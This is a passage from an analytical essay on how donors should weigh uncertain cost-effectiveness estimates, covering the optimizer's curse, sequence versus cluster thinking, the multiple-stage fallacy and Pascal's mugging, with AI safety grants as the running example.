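The choice matters at least as much for AI safety. NunoSempere's benchmark of $27 million per basis point works out at about $33 per life, which is roughly 150 times as good as malaria nets. If that figure has an error of one order of magnitude, log-normal priors give these results:

| Typical project in the reference class | Spread of the prior | Adjusted mean, compared with malaria nets |
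|---|---|---|
| As good as malaria nets | One order of magnitude | 46 times as good |
| A hundredth as good | One order of magnitude | 4.6 times as good |
| A hundredth as good | Half an order of magnitude | About a ninth as good |

A donor could defend any of these rows. They could choose the first if they see AI safety grants as the work of careful people looking for the best use of money, or the third if they see them as ordinary attempts to change the future of a technology. Which option is the best buy depends on the row, even though the evidence about AI is the same in each.

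Karnofsky preferred to set the prior by intuition, because his intuition draws on far more experience than he could write down. He conceded that this can become an excuse for believing what one likes. Kaas doubted that anyone's experience is broad enough, since people mostly see the small and immediate results of what they do. Similarly, someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere can expect the first one they see in the southern hemisphere to be white, but not at odds of a million to one.

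An estimate may also include a prior already, in which case adjusting it counts the same doubts twice. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* gives this as a reason against adjusting the total as well. GiveWell's researchers already make sceptical corrections to the inputs, so the inputs usually reflect what they believe after weighing the evidence. To adjust the total properly, they would have to remove these corrections and then move the result towards a prior for that kind of programme.

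The AI figures also already include a prior. NunoSempere capped the field's effect at 2% of existential risk because a larger effect seemed implausible. A donor who shares that judgement would count it twice by discounting the benchmark again, but one who thinks the field has probably achieved nothing should discount it further.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A donor can also ask how likely it is that the reasoning behind an estimate contains a serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to do this for very small risks. Their main case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would destroy the Earth. When a safety report calculates a risk of one in a billion, that is the risk if its argument is sound. The full probability is

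**P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)**

Suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. That possibility adds one in a million to the risk, making it about a thousand times what the report calculated. Ord and colleagues had evidence that flaws are at least this common. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. An earlier American accelerator had run for five years before anyone noticed a gap in its safety analysis. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the argument to law, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such a figure is so much larger that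 a court can learn almost nothing from it.

For AI, the correction can raise or lower an estimate. Suppose a sceptic's argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.001%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then about 0.1%, a hundred times the sceptic's figure. If an advocate calculates that a grant removes one basis point of risk, but there is a 90% chance that the reasoning is wrong and the grant does nothing, the expected reduction is a tenth of a basis point. A forecast of a 10% risk would hardly change unless the argument behind it were very doubtful.

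Karnofsky objected to a passage in which Ord and colleagues apply the method to their own paper. They suppose "very pessimistically" that there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value. A risk reported as one in a billion would still become one in ten million, a hundred times higher. Karnofsky saw this as another flat discount, which makes an aggressive claim look conservative.

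His objection is stronger for the value of a grant than for the collider. A probability can't exceed 1, so nobody can overcome a 90% discount on it by naming ever larger numbers. The number of future lives has no such limit, so the weight a donor gives to an argument about it should depend on how extravagant the conclusion is. Power-law priors include this dependence because they assign lower probabilities to higher values, even though the resulting discount is constant.

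The method also needs a probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues write that hardly anyone has much idea what that number should be for the collider. For AI, a donor would have to base it on what they believed before reading the argument, and would again have to choose a reference class.

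## Why the highest of many estimates is usually too high

Most donors compare estimates for many projects and fund the project with the highest, which is probably too high even if the estimator has no tendency to exaggerate. James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Similarly, when builders bid for a contract, each guesses what the job will cost, and the lowest bidder has probably guessed too low and may lose money.

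### How unbiased estimates produce a biased winner

Suppose that three projects are all truly worth 0, and that each estimate has a random error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is the one with the highest error, and it averages 0.85. With 10 such projects, the highest estimate averages 1.54, and with 100 it averages about 2.5.

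The effect doesn't depend on the projects being equal. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof:

1. The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as the truly best project's estimate, or the donor would not have chosen it.
2. The chosen project's true value is no higher than the best project's true value.
3. So the chosen project's true value minus its estimate is no higher than the same difference for the best project.
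4. For the best project, that difference averages zero, because its estimate is unbiased. For the chosen project, it averages less than zero whenever the donor has some chance of choosing wrongly.

The curse is milder when projects really differ in value. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error in their original figures for three projects. If each project is better than the next by one standard deviation of the error, the donor picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 standard deviations on average, rather than the 0.22 originally reported. With gaps of three standard deviations, the average overestimate falls to 0.07.

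The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. In simulated experiments, Berman, Zhang and Zhao measured the two problems separately (*Valuing Winners*, 2026). Raw estimates were the best guide to which option to pick, but when the options were similar, corrected estimates predicted the winner's performance better. A donor whose estimates are all equally reliable should still fund the top-ranked project, but expect it to achieve less than estimated.

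### Errors of a factor of ten

Estimates of what a grant achieves are often several times too high or too low, so it makes sense to measure their errors in orders of magnitude. If the estimates for 100 equally good projects have errors with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the highest estimate will be about 300 (10^2.5) times too high.

| Equally good projects compared | Typical overestimate of the top one, errors of one order of magnitude | Errors of two orders of magnitude |
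|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 times | 50 times |
| 10 | 35 times | 1,200 times |
| 100 | 320 times | 100,000 times |

NunoSempere's benchmark made AI safety look about 150 times as good as malaria nets. If the errors in such estimates had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the highest-rated of about 40 equally good projects would show an advantage that large by luck alone.

These figures assume the errors are independent. If every estimate relied on the same wrong assumption and was too high by the same factor, the ranking would still be correct, and choosing the top project would add no further error.

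### Why speculative causes gain the most

A reader of Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated the problem with ten boxes of gold coins. One box contains 50 coins and has an exact label. The other nine contain 45 each, but their labels are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins, and passes over the box with 50 because its label had no chance of being too high.

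The blogger titotal simulated this effect with charities in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), using 15 "grounded" projects and 15 "speculative" ones. The true values of both kinds had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million, but the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for grounded projects and 200 for speculative ones. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. With these settings, the speculative project with the highest estimate appears to save about 390 lives per $1 million on average but actually saves about 80. The grounded project with the highest estimate appears to save about 190 and actually saves about 155.

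In this case the curse makes both the forecast and the decision worse. This result depends on the assumption that the true values of speculative projects vary no more than those of grounded ones. If the speculative projects' true values had a standard deviation of 400 lives, their estimates would need no larger a discount than the estimates for grounded projects. Supporters of AI safety believe something like this, since they think the best work on AI could do far more good than the best health programme.

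### Choosing a cause is also a selection

Someone who has only ever estimated the risk from AI may think that the curse doesn't apply to them. But people ask about AI, and not about supervolcanoes, partly because others compared many dangers and put AI near the top. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), titotal models that comparison:

1. An evaluator considers 100 threats, including those that people dismiss after a quick calculation.
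2. The true probabilities follow a power law that starts at 1 in 10 million, and a threat ten times as likely is ten times as rare.
3. Each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, which titotal based on how widely experts disagree.
4. The top threat typically looks about 1% likely to cause extinction, and the typical overestimate is a factor of about 60,000.

The table above gives about 100,000 for 100 identical threats, so the true differences between threats hardly matter in this model. One reader objected that titotal had made the true risks too similar and the errors too large. Another pointed out that almost no threats in the model are truly likely. Under its power law, only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1%, so the model mostly reflects a strong prior belief that AI is safe. When titotal reran it with more varied threats and smaller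 errors, the typical overestimate was still more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut would reduce Ord's 10% for AI to 0.1%, the figure that Greaves and MacAskill called highly conservative.

Another version of the model gives half the threats, the grounded ones, errors of one order of magnitude and the other half, the speculative ones, errors of two. The top speculative threat typically looks 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one is really four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord rated AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. titotal concludes only that someone who trusts the nuclear estimate much more than the AI estimate could reasonably think nuclear war is the greater danger.

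The curse can explain why people first singled out AI, but it doesn't apply to later, independent evidence. The same reader who criticised the power law argued that many researchers became concerned independently, and that newer AI systems have since given them more reason to worry. titotal replies in the post that the groups that rank these risks have long influenced one another. Test results from new systems are better evidence that the concern isn't explained by the curse than more surveys of people already working on the problem.

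### The standard cure

Following Smith and Winkler, Muehlhauser recommended adjusting every estimate with a prior and then ranking the projects by the adjusted values, a solution he called "rather straightforward". In titotal's charity simulation, the adjustment multiplies the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. A grounded project then ranks first 90% of the time, the choice between grounded and speculative projects is right 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is no longer too high on average.

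The correction works well for organisations that keep good records. The technology company Meta runs thousands of experiments on its products, so it can use past results to learn how large effects usually are. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples. A standard adjustment brought the first estimates 12% closer to the repeat results. It also lowered the estimates for some real successes too much, because large effects were more common than its normal prior implied. A version that adjusted extreme results less brought the estimates 21% closer.

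### The wrong-way reduction

Nobody can repeat an AI safety grant many times and count how often extinction follows. Christian Smith, who had led GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, made this objection in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). "Wrong-way reduction" is the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something people don't have. Here the method requires a well-founded prior and the size of the errors, and for most philanthropic causes nobody has measured either.

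People who lack data can still invent a prior, but Christian Smith doubted that this helps. He described trying to guess the chance that someone will copy a human brain into a computer in his lifetime. He thought of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromised on 1 in 1,000. He also criticised Karnofsky's preference for setting priors by intuition. Smith argued that if Karnofsky had a prior, he could draw it and do the calculation, and that otherwise he was using ordinary good judgement and calling it Bayesian.

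In the post's forum discussion, one critic replied that every way of choosing has its own version of the curse. Christian Smith had suggested favouring projects that look good under several models, but some projects will pass that test by luck too. The critic also asked how anyone could correct for the curse without using probabilities. Smith answered that he wanted people to acknowledge a hard problem and was not offering a complete solution.

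His objection is a good reason to distrust any exact correction. In the simple model with normal distributions, a donor should keep 80% of an estimate if the errors are half as spread out as the true values, 20% if they are twice as spread out, and 1% if they are ten times as spread out. A donor who doesn't know which ratio is right can't say how much an AI safety estimate should fall. But using the raw estimate means assuming that the errors are negligible, which is the least plausible assumption.

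### Planning for one's own optimism

The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell applies the same idea to very small probabilities in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a dialogue between Pascal and his friend Arnauld. Pascal has just handed his wallet to a stranger who claimed magical powers and promised him an enormous number of happy days. He values the wallet at one happy day, so the trade seemed worthwhile to him even at a probability of 10^-16. Arnauld asks him to plan for the next mugger and to allow for his own mistakes.

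Suppose half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest, the other half have a 10^-20 chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. Whatever he guesses, their average chance is about 5 × 10^-17. Each mugger offers just enough to make the offer worth 1.5 days by Pascal's guess.

- If Pascal guesses 10^-16, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 days. The offer is really worth about 0.75 days, so he should plan to refuse.
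- If Pascal guesses 10^-20, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^20 days. The offer is really worth about 7,500 days, so he should plan to accept.

People who expect to make mistakes in their estimates have reason to distrust a surprisingly high one, but they must also raise a surprisingly low one. Pascal decides to refuse muggers who seem especially honest and to pay those who seem especially dishonest. Arnauld admits that this plan doesn't completely reassure him.

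Arnauld also tries a model with a log-normal prior centred on 10^-16, a spread of two orders of magnitude and estimation errors of three. He says Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225, which would protect him from an offer that looks worth 100 times the wallet. This appears to be a mistake. The prior's long upper tail puts the average probability at about 4 × 10^-12, so an estimate of 10^-12 is below average and should be raised to about 2.6 × 10^-12. An estimate of 10^-10 should be divided by about 9, not by about 5,000, as Russell says.

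His main conclusion still holds after the correction. This discount is finite, like a flat one, so a mugger can overcome it by promising more. But if donors to AI safety count only people alive now, the benefit can't exceed 8 billion lives, so a finite discount can settle the question for them.

### What a grantmaker can do without a full model

The simplest remedy is a second estimate. A grantmaker can choose a project using one set of estimates, then ask somebody who hasn't seen them to estimate the chosen project's value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that this second estimate is right on average if it is unbiased and independent, because its errors didn't affect the choice.

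Grantmakers should give extra checking to the projects at the top of the list, because those estimates are the most likely to be too high. If they check only the first project, its estimate will probably fall, and they may then choose the runner-up without having checked it. They should also record how many projects they considered, including those they rejected in five minutes, because how much the highest estimate is likely to overstate a project's value depends on that number.

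A rougher estimate should have to beat the alternatives by a larger margin. GiveWell does something similar for deworming, where most of the estimated benefit depends on follow-ups to a single experiment. It multiplies the measured effect by 0.13. titotal asks what the multiplier should be for a cause with no experiments.

Christian Smith recommends asking experts who think in different ways, and funding some projects whose results people can observe soon. The 2026 forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals begin to do this. After a few dozen such grants, a funder would know roughly how large its errors are when it predicts short-term results. It would still have to guess how much larger those errors are when it predicts the effect on extinction.

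## Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

After correcting an estimate for its likely errors, a donor must still decide how much weight to give it relative to everything else they know. In his June 2014 GiveWell essay *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Karnofsky described two styles of reasoning that weigh estimates differently. He thought donors would make better choices if they limited how much a rough calculation could influence a decision, however large its result.

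### One model or several

Sequence thinking means deciding by a single model of the world. A donor breaks the decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever the guesses imply. Most of the cost-per-life estimates for AI safety use sequence thinking. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives and weighing the conclusions from each. The perspectives might include a detailed calculation, expert opinion, and a crude pattern such as "plans like this usually fail".

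Both styles can use expected-value calculations and the same facts, but they differ in how much an uncertain line of argument may count. A sequence thinker puts doubts into the formula as discounts and follows the result. A cluster thinker limits the weight of each perspective according to its robustness, Karnofsky's word for how likely a conclusion is to still hold after more information and thought. With this limit, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

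Cluster thinkers often also accept what Karnofsky called regression to normality, the principle that the stranger the action an argument recommends, the more robust the argument has to be. A donor can apply this by treating "conventional wisdom is correct" as one of the perspectives they weigh.

The two styles agree when a calculation is robust enough, as in much of engineering, because it then outweighs everything else.

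### When severe discounts make no difference

Karnofsky compared a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, with one that does basic research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar and then applies discounts:

| Reason for the discount | Vaccines | Space research |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about the evidence and the calculation | 50% | 95% |
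| Doubts about the organisation | 50% | 75% |
| Experts prefer the vaccine charity | – | 80% |
| Charities like the vaccine charity have better records | – | 95% |
| **Share of the estimate that remains** | **1/4** | **1/8,000** |

Even after discounts this large, the space charity comes out ahead if its raw estimate is more than 2,000 times higher. Estimates that count future people can differ by that much, and Greaves and MacAskill's span a factor of ten billion. If the space charity's raw estimate is a billion times higher, it is still 500,000 times higher after the discounts, and the donor could cut it by another 99% without changing the decision. The calculation includes expert opinion and track records, but they have almost no chance of changing the outcome.

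A cluster thinker starts from the same facts. The estimate that the vaccine charity saves lives cheaply is unlikely to be badly wrong, so it is a major point in that charity's favour. The space charity comes out ahead in the calculation even after the discounts, but the calculation is so uncertain that this is only a minor point in its favour. The vaccine charity also seems better run, experts prefer it, and similar charities have done well. The cluster thinker therefore chooses the vaccine charity, and would do so even if the space charity's estimate were a trillion times higher. This decision doesn't require settling how likely space colonisation is or what it would be worth.

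### The case for a limit

Karnofsky's first argument is that one badly wrong probability can ruin an estimate made by multiplying several together. The economist Robin Hanson defended cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, with ten propositions that he thought were each 50–80% likely. Multiplied together, they give a probability between 0.1% and 11%. If the probability of one proposition should have been 1 in 100,000, the result would be at least 50,000 times too high. Overlooking an equally unlikely condition would cause a similar error. Karnofsky thought that such mistakes usually make unconventional plans look better than they are.

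A sequence thinker could reply by adding a discount for mistakes. Karnofsky answers that people choose the size of that discount with the same unreliable judgement. He imagined a drunk person who has found an argument for jumping from a height. This person would do better to follow a fixed rule against doing anything so strange than to estimate how much alcohol has distorted the argument. The analogy is convincing when normal behaviour is safe. It applies less well to a choice between donating to malaria nets and donating to AI research, because neither donation is reckless and, if the danger from AI is real, carrying on as normal isn't safe.

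Karnofsky also pointed out that successful forecasters tend to combine several models, and that if one component of a system differs from the others by a factor of 10^10, the likely cause is a programming error. He quoted the American election forecaster Nate Silver, who worries whenever his forecasts differ radically from his competitors'. But election forecasters can learn from past results which models deserve weight, and nobody can do this for preventing extinction. Robert Wiblin, commenting on the GiveWell essay, suggested that cluster thinking may make mistakes rarer but concentrate them in the cases where a neglected consideration was enormously important. A donor could then be right more often and still do less good in total. Karnofsky disagreed, because he thought the drunk person's jump was a bad bet in expectation as well as in the typical case.

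Karnofsky's argument about unknown unknowns starts from the claim that donors never think of most effects of their donations. A formula leaves these effects out, but he believed expert opinion and ordinary moral rules often predict whether they will be good or bad. He gave no data for this. The speedup in AI that Dickens blamed on safety research is a good example of an effect that a calculation can miss, though it is far from obvious that expert opinion would have predicted it.

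Finally, Karnofsky worried about people who use a grand goal to justify terrible acts, as some Marxists did. He thought the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends should be. He admitted that cluster thinking is an incomplete defence, because fanatics overrate the robustness of their own beliefs and a preference for normal behaviour can support bad customs. A simple rule against harming people would give much of the same protection, without limiting how much a calculation can influence a choice between two harmless grants.

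### Does the mathematics produce the limit?

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tried to formalize the idea. He began with two bets that each pay $100. One pays if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays if a little-known business goes public. The investor guesses that this is 60% likely, then lowers the estimate to 50% to be cautious. Both bets have expected winnings of $50, but a little research could greatly change the figure for the business.

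He therefore gave every perspective two numbers, the expected value e that it implies and a standard deviation u for how far e might move if somebody improved the model. If these movements follow independent normal distributions, the combined value is

**(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) / (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)**

This is Amodei's 2011 formula, extended to any number of models.

Suppose someone claims that a donation will save 10^50 lives. A donor who feels too unsure to give the claim a probability below one in a million might calculate an expected 10^44 lives saved. Karnofsky objected that this turns confusion into great confidence in a surprising conclusion. He argued that if the donor has no idea, every order of magnitude up to 10^49 lives is about equally plausible. Such a flat distribution contains almost no information, so combining it with what the donor already believed about charities in general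 barely changes those beliefs.

*Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* applies this to a woman called Alice, whose friend wants $1,000 for a smartphone start-up. She roughly calculates that her stake will be worth $20,000 in five years, but she could imagine anything from $20 to $20 million. The record of similar investors suggests $1,454, and two friends' opinions suggest about $500. Karnofsky and a colleague combined the three models and then varied the first. They published the medians, and he later added the means in the comments on the GiveWell essay.

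| Alice's own calculation | Combined median | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000, very uncertain | $960 | $5,289 |
| $10^50, far more uncertain | $896 | $5,310 |
| At least $10,000, with 80% confidence | $6,569 | $11,674 |

Adding dozens of zeros to Alice's estimate hardly changes either average, while making it more reliable changes both a great deal, which is how the limit should work. But the two averages lead to opposite conclusions about the original offer. Alice loses $40 by the median, so on that measure she should keep her money. Someone who maximises expected value should use the mean, by which Alice gets back more than five times what she put in.

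The limit also depends on how the models relate to each other. The formula treats each model as a slightly inaccurate measurement of the same quantity. Nick Beckstead tested this in the comments with one model that gives a value of 1,000, with an error of 10, and another that gives 10,000, with an error of 100. The formula combines them into 1,089, which is nearly impossible under either model. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, replied that when two models with such small stated errors disagree this much, one of them is probably badly wrong.

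Beckstead instead proposed weighting each model by the probability that it is right and taking the average. With equal probabilities, his two models average 5,500. This method puts no limit on the result, because a 1% chance that the 10^50 model is right adds 10^48 lives. Karnofsky answered that real perspectives overlap and aren't mutually exclusive. That is reasonable for a pair such as "experts are doubtful" and "the calculation looks good". Still, the limit comes from his choice of how to combine models and from the donor's judgement that a calculation is nearly worthless as evidence, and the algebra doesn't support either assumption. Karnofsky didn't present the algebra as a proof, and he said the framework might be badly flawed.

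He also denied that it rules out work on extinction. He trusted, among other perspectives, the view that people should take precautions against the most threatening risks they can think of. He added that a donor who gets to know the people and issues can reduce the uncertainty enough to justify supporting a charity with a very small chance of success.

### What a limit can miss

Karnofsky thought the world needs more of both kinds of thinking, but especially sequence thinking. Sequence thinking is better at producing ideas that contradict conventional wisdom, and it sets out assumptions so others can criticise them. It also counters people's tendency to react to a million deaths much as they would to a thousand. He recommended sequence thinking for exploring a subject and cluster thinking for making the final choice.

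His own record shows how a limit can go wrong. In the GiveWell essay, he listed ideas he first resisted and later came to see as extremely important, including the case for giving to poor countries and the views of effective altruists focused on the long-term future about which global risks are most worrying. These ideas had looked to him like naive chains of logic until he learned how much research lay behind them. A donor who judges robustness by first impressions will probably make the same mistake with any unfamiliar subject.

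Wiblin described a case in which the limit ignores a real difference in scale. A donor who believes that nothing exists beyond the solar system gives a space charity five out of five for importance, but still prefers another charity. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10^22 times larger than the donor thought. The space charity already has full marks, so the decision stays the same. Karnofsky thought this could be perfectly rational, and it could be if the donor's main doubt is whether the charity makes colonisation more likely, because the discovery is no evidence about that. But limiting the whole calculation because one part is a guess also discards what the donor does know well, such as the size of the universe.

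Beckstead objected that a very uncertain but very important argument should sometimes win. If somebody has several solid but minor reasons to do something, such as good manners and company policy, and one shaky reason to think it could cause a nuclear meltdown, they shouldn't do it. Karnofsky replied that moderately certain arguments can matter a lot when the stakes are high, and that only extremely uncertain ones must count for little. This answers the meltdown example, but the essay gives donors no rule for deciding whether the arguments about AI risk are moderately certain or extremely uncertain.

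Carl Shulman offered a different remedy for absurdly lopsided comparisons. He thought they often arise when someone makes the most ambitious case for one cause and only a modest case for another, for example by counting future generations only for the first. If donors made the most ambitious plausible case for every cause, the best options would no longer differ by ten orders of magnitude. Karnofsky agreed that this would narrow the gaps but expected the remaining guesses to be uncertain enough to dominate the result.

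Some critics doubt that the distinction is clear, because any cost-effectiveness estimate chains assumptions together and a careful analyst already consults several kinds of evidence about each one. Karnofsky gave the Copenhagen Consensus as an example of an organisation that relies on sequence thinking, but it asks a panel of economists to produce the final ranking, which Benjamin Todd thought looked like cluster thinking. The clearest test is whether uncertainty can change the decision. An estimate of 1 with a range from 0 to 2 has the same expected value as an estimate of 1 with a range from −99 to 101. Someone who treats the two alike is a sequence thinker, however much evidence they consulted.

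Cluster thinking is also easy to abuse. Helen Toner, another commenter, noticed that it resembles rationalisation, in which someone who loses one argument produces another. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook each for the other.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Karnofsky feared that chains of guesses make unusual plans look too good, but they can also make a real danger look too unlikely. In a 2016 Facebook post, Yudkowsky described what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many steps that must all happen, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities, and concludes that the outcome is very improbable.

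His example came from the forecaster Nate Silver, whom Karnofsky had quoted with approval. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but *Multiple stage fallacy*, a short account of the idea, reports that prediction markets put the chance at 75%. Trump won the nomination.

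Yudkowsky identified three mistakes behind such results. When people estimate the probability of a late step, they fail to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. A candidate who has already won four stages, for example, is probably stronger than anyone thought, which should raise the estimate for the fifth. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Finally, they avoid probabilities close to 100%, so every step they add lowers the overall probability.

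Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, applied this to AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, had estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Soares pointed out that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%. Multiplying the steps then gives 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the evidence. His own quick guesses showed a smaller version of the effect, coming to 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

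The bias runs the other way when any one of several events would be enough to produce the outcome. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must all hold, with one by Soares, in which any of several conditions can cause a catastrophe. Six independent routes to disaster, each 50% likely, would leave a 1.6% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that some claims really do require many things to happen together, such as the prediction that a person will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Shortening the list of steps is therefore not enough, and an analyst has to find steps that match the problem.

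A more recent dispute shows how much the conditional probabilities matter. Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five probabilities to estimate the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone:

1. People build superintelligent agents (90%).
2. Ordinary training fails to make them safe (30%).
3. Better methods fail too (30%).
4. Nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss (40%).
5. The systems are able to overpower humanity (80%).

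Bentham's Bulldog's figures multiply to 2.6%. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused him of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had already said that each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened, but Harms thought he hadn't adjusted them enough. If ordinary training fails, for example, alignment is probably harder than people hoped, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising steps 3 and 4 to 60% each would triple the product to 7.8%.

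None of this makes multiplying probabilities a mistake. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's cryonics estimate an egregious example, but Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume the earlier steps had happened. He also asked for more evidence about how well the method works before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter on the post passed on a recollection that the top forecasters in a large tournament had used the method all the time.

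Karnofsky and Yudkowsky can both be right about the same AI safety estimate. The probability of catastrophe may be too low because the estimator chose cautious values for many steps, while the effect of the grant may be too high because the estimator overlooked an obstacle. The 18 premises in *Charting the precipice* could have both problems. A useful check is to estimate the total directly, estimate it again with the steps divided differently, and look for the reason if the results differ. Cotton-Barratt recommended something similar for models in general. This check uses several models to find mistakes, and a sequence thinker can do it without accepting any limit on how much one model influences the decision.

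### One grant, judged both ways

Suppose a donor can give $10 million to an AI safety group or spend it on malaria nets, which would save 2,000 lives at $5,000 each. A sequence thinker might reason as follows:

1. At NunoSempere's benchmark of $27 million per basis point, the grant removes 0.37 basis points of extinction risk, which is about 296,000 present lives in expectation.
2. The donor cuts this by 39% for the chance of doing harm (using Rethink Priorities' default settings), by 50% because new money probably achieves less than past money, by 75% for doubts about the group, and by 90% because the benchmark depends on a guess.
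3. About 2,300 lives remain, so the grant narrowly beats the nets.
4. If the donor also counts 10^14 future lives, the 2,300 becomes 28 million.

Discounts of this kind matter when the comparison counts only present lives, because a final cut of 95% instead of 90% would make the nets the better choice, but they make no difference once future lives are included.

A cluster thinker lists perspectives and limits each one. The weights here are invented for illustration:

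| Perspective | Favours | Support | Most it can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation for people alive now | AI grant | Weak | 1 |
| Calculation that includes future people | AI grant | Weak | 1 |
| Precaution against the worst foreseeable dangers | AI grant | Moderate | 2 |
| Evidence that this kind of work succeeds | Malaria nets | Strong | 3 |
| Chance to check the results and learn from them | Malaria nets | Strong | 2 |

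The nets win by 5 to 4, and they would still win if the future held ten billion times as many people. But small changes to the scoring can alter the result. If the donor adds "many AI researchers take the danger seriously" and gives it 2, the grant wins by 6 to 5. If the donor then decides that the two calculations share the same guess and should count only once, the score is tied. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that in Karnofsky's framework, a slight variation on an existing model can change the result while adding hardly any information. Two cluster thinkers who disagree about the grant may also struggle to see why, whereas two sequence thinkers can compare their discounts line by line.

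Different evidence would change the two donors' minds. A new estimate of how many people could live in the galaxy might greatly change the sequence thinker's answer without affecting the cluster thinker's. An independent study of what AI safety research has achieved could persuade the cluster thinker, because it might justify raising the first row from 1 to 3. A funder with enough money can pay for both the grant and the nets. Karnofsky thought large funders should support several causes even when the assumptions behind them conflict, an approach Open Philanthropy later called worldview diversification.

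## Whether funding AI safety is a bet on a tiny probability

Karnofsky's limit protects donors from shaky estimates, but some philosophers doubt that donors should act on tiny probabilities even when the evidence for them is good. Suppose a donor knew for certain that a gift had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. The gift would save eight present lives in expectation, but it would almost certainly achieve nothing. Critics often say that anyone who gives on this basis has fallen for Pascal's mugging.

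### The mugger's offer

The thought experiment comes from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

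Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities, halving the probability for every extra bit in the shortest description. Since 3^^^^3, an enormous number, takes only a few symbols to write, a mugger can raise the stakes far faster than the threat's probability falls. Most people would dismiss the threat and keep their money, but this AI would multiply the stakes by the probability and pay.

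Russell's dialogue continues a scene from *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), which uses smaller numbers. The stranger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the stranger will keep his promise. That makes the offer worth 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

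Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. Under Karnofsky's normal prior, for example, raising the promise lowers the offer's expected value. This reply works whenever the probability falls faster than the promise grows, but philosophers also want to know what to do when it doesn't.

Fanaticism is the view that for any probability above zero and any finite good, there is some larger finite good such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the smaller one for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value has to accept this.

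### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

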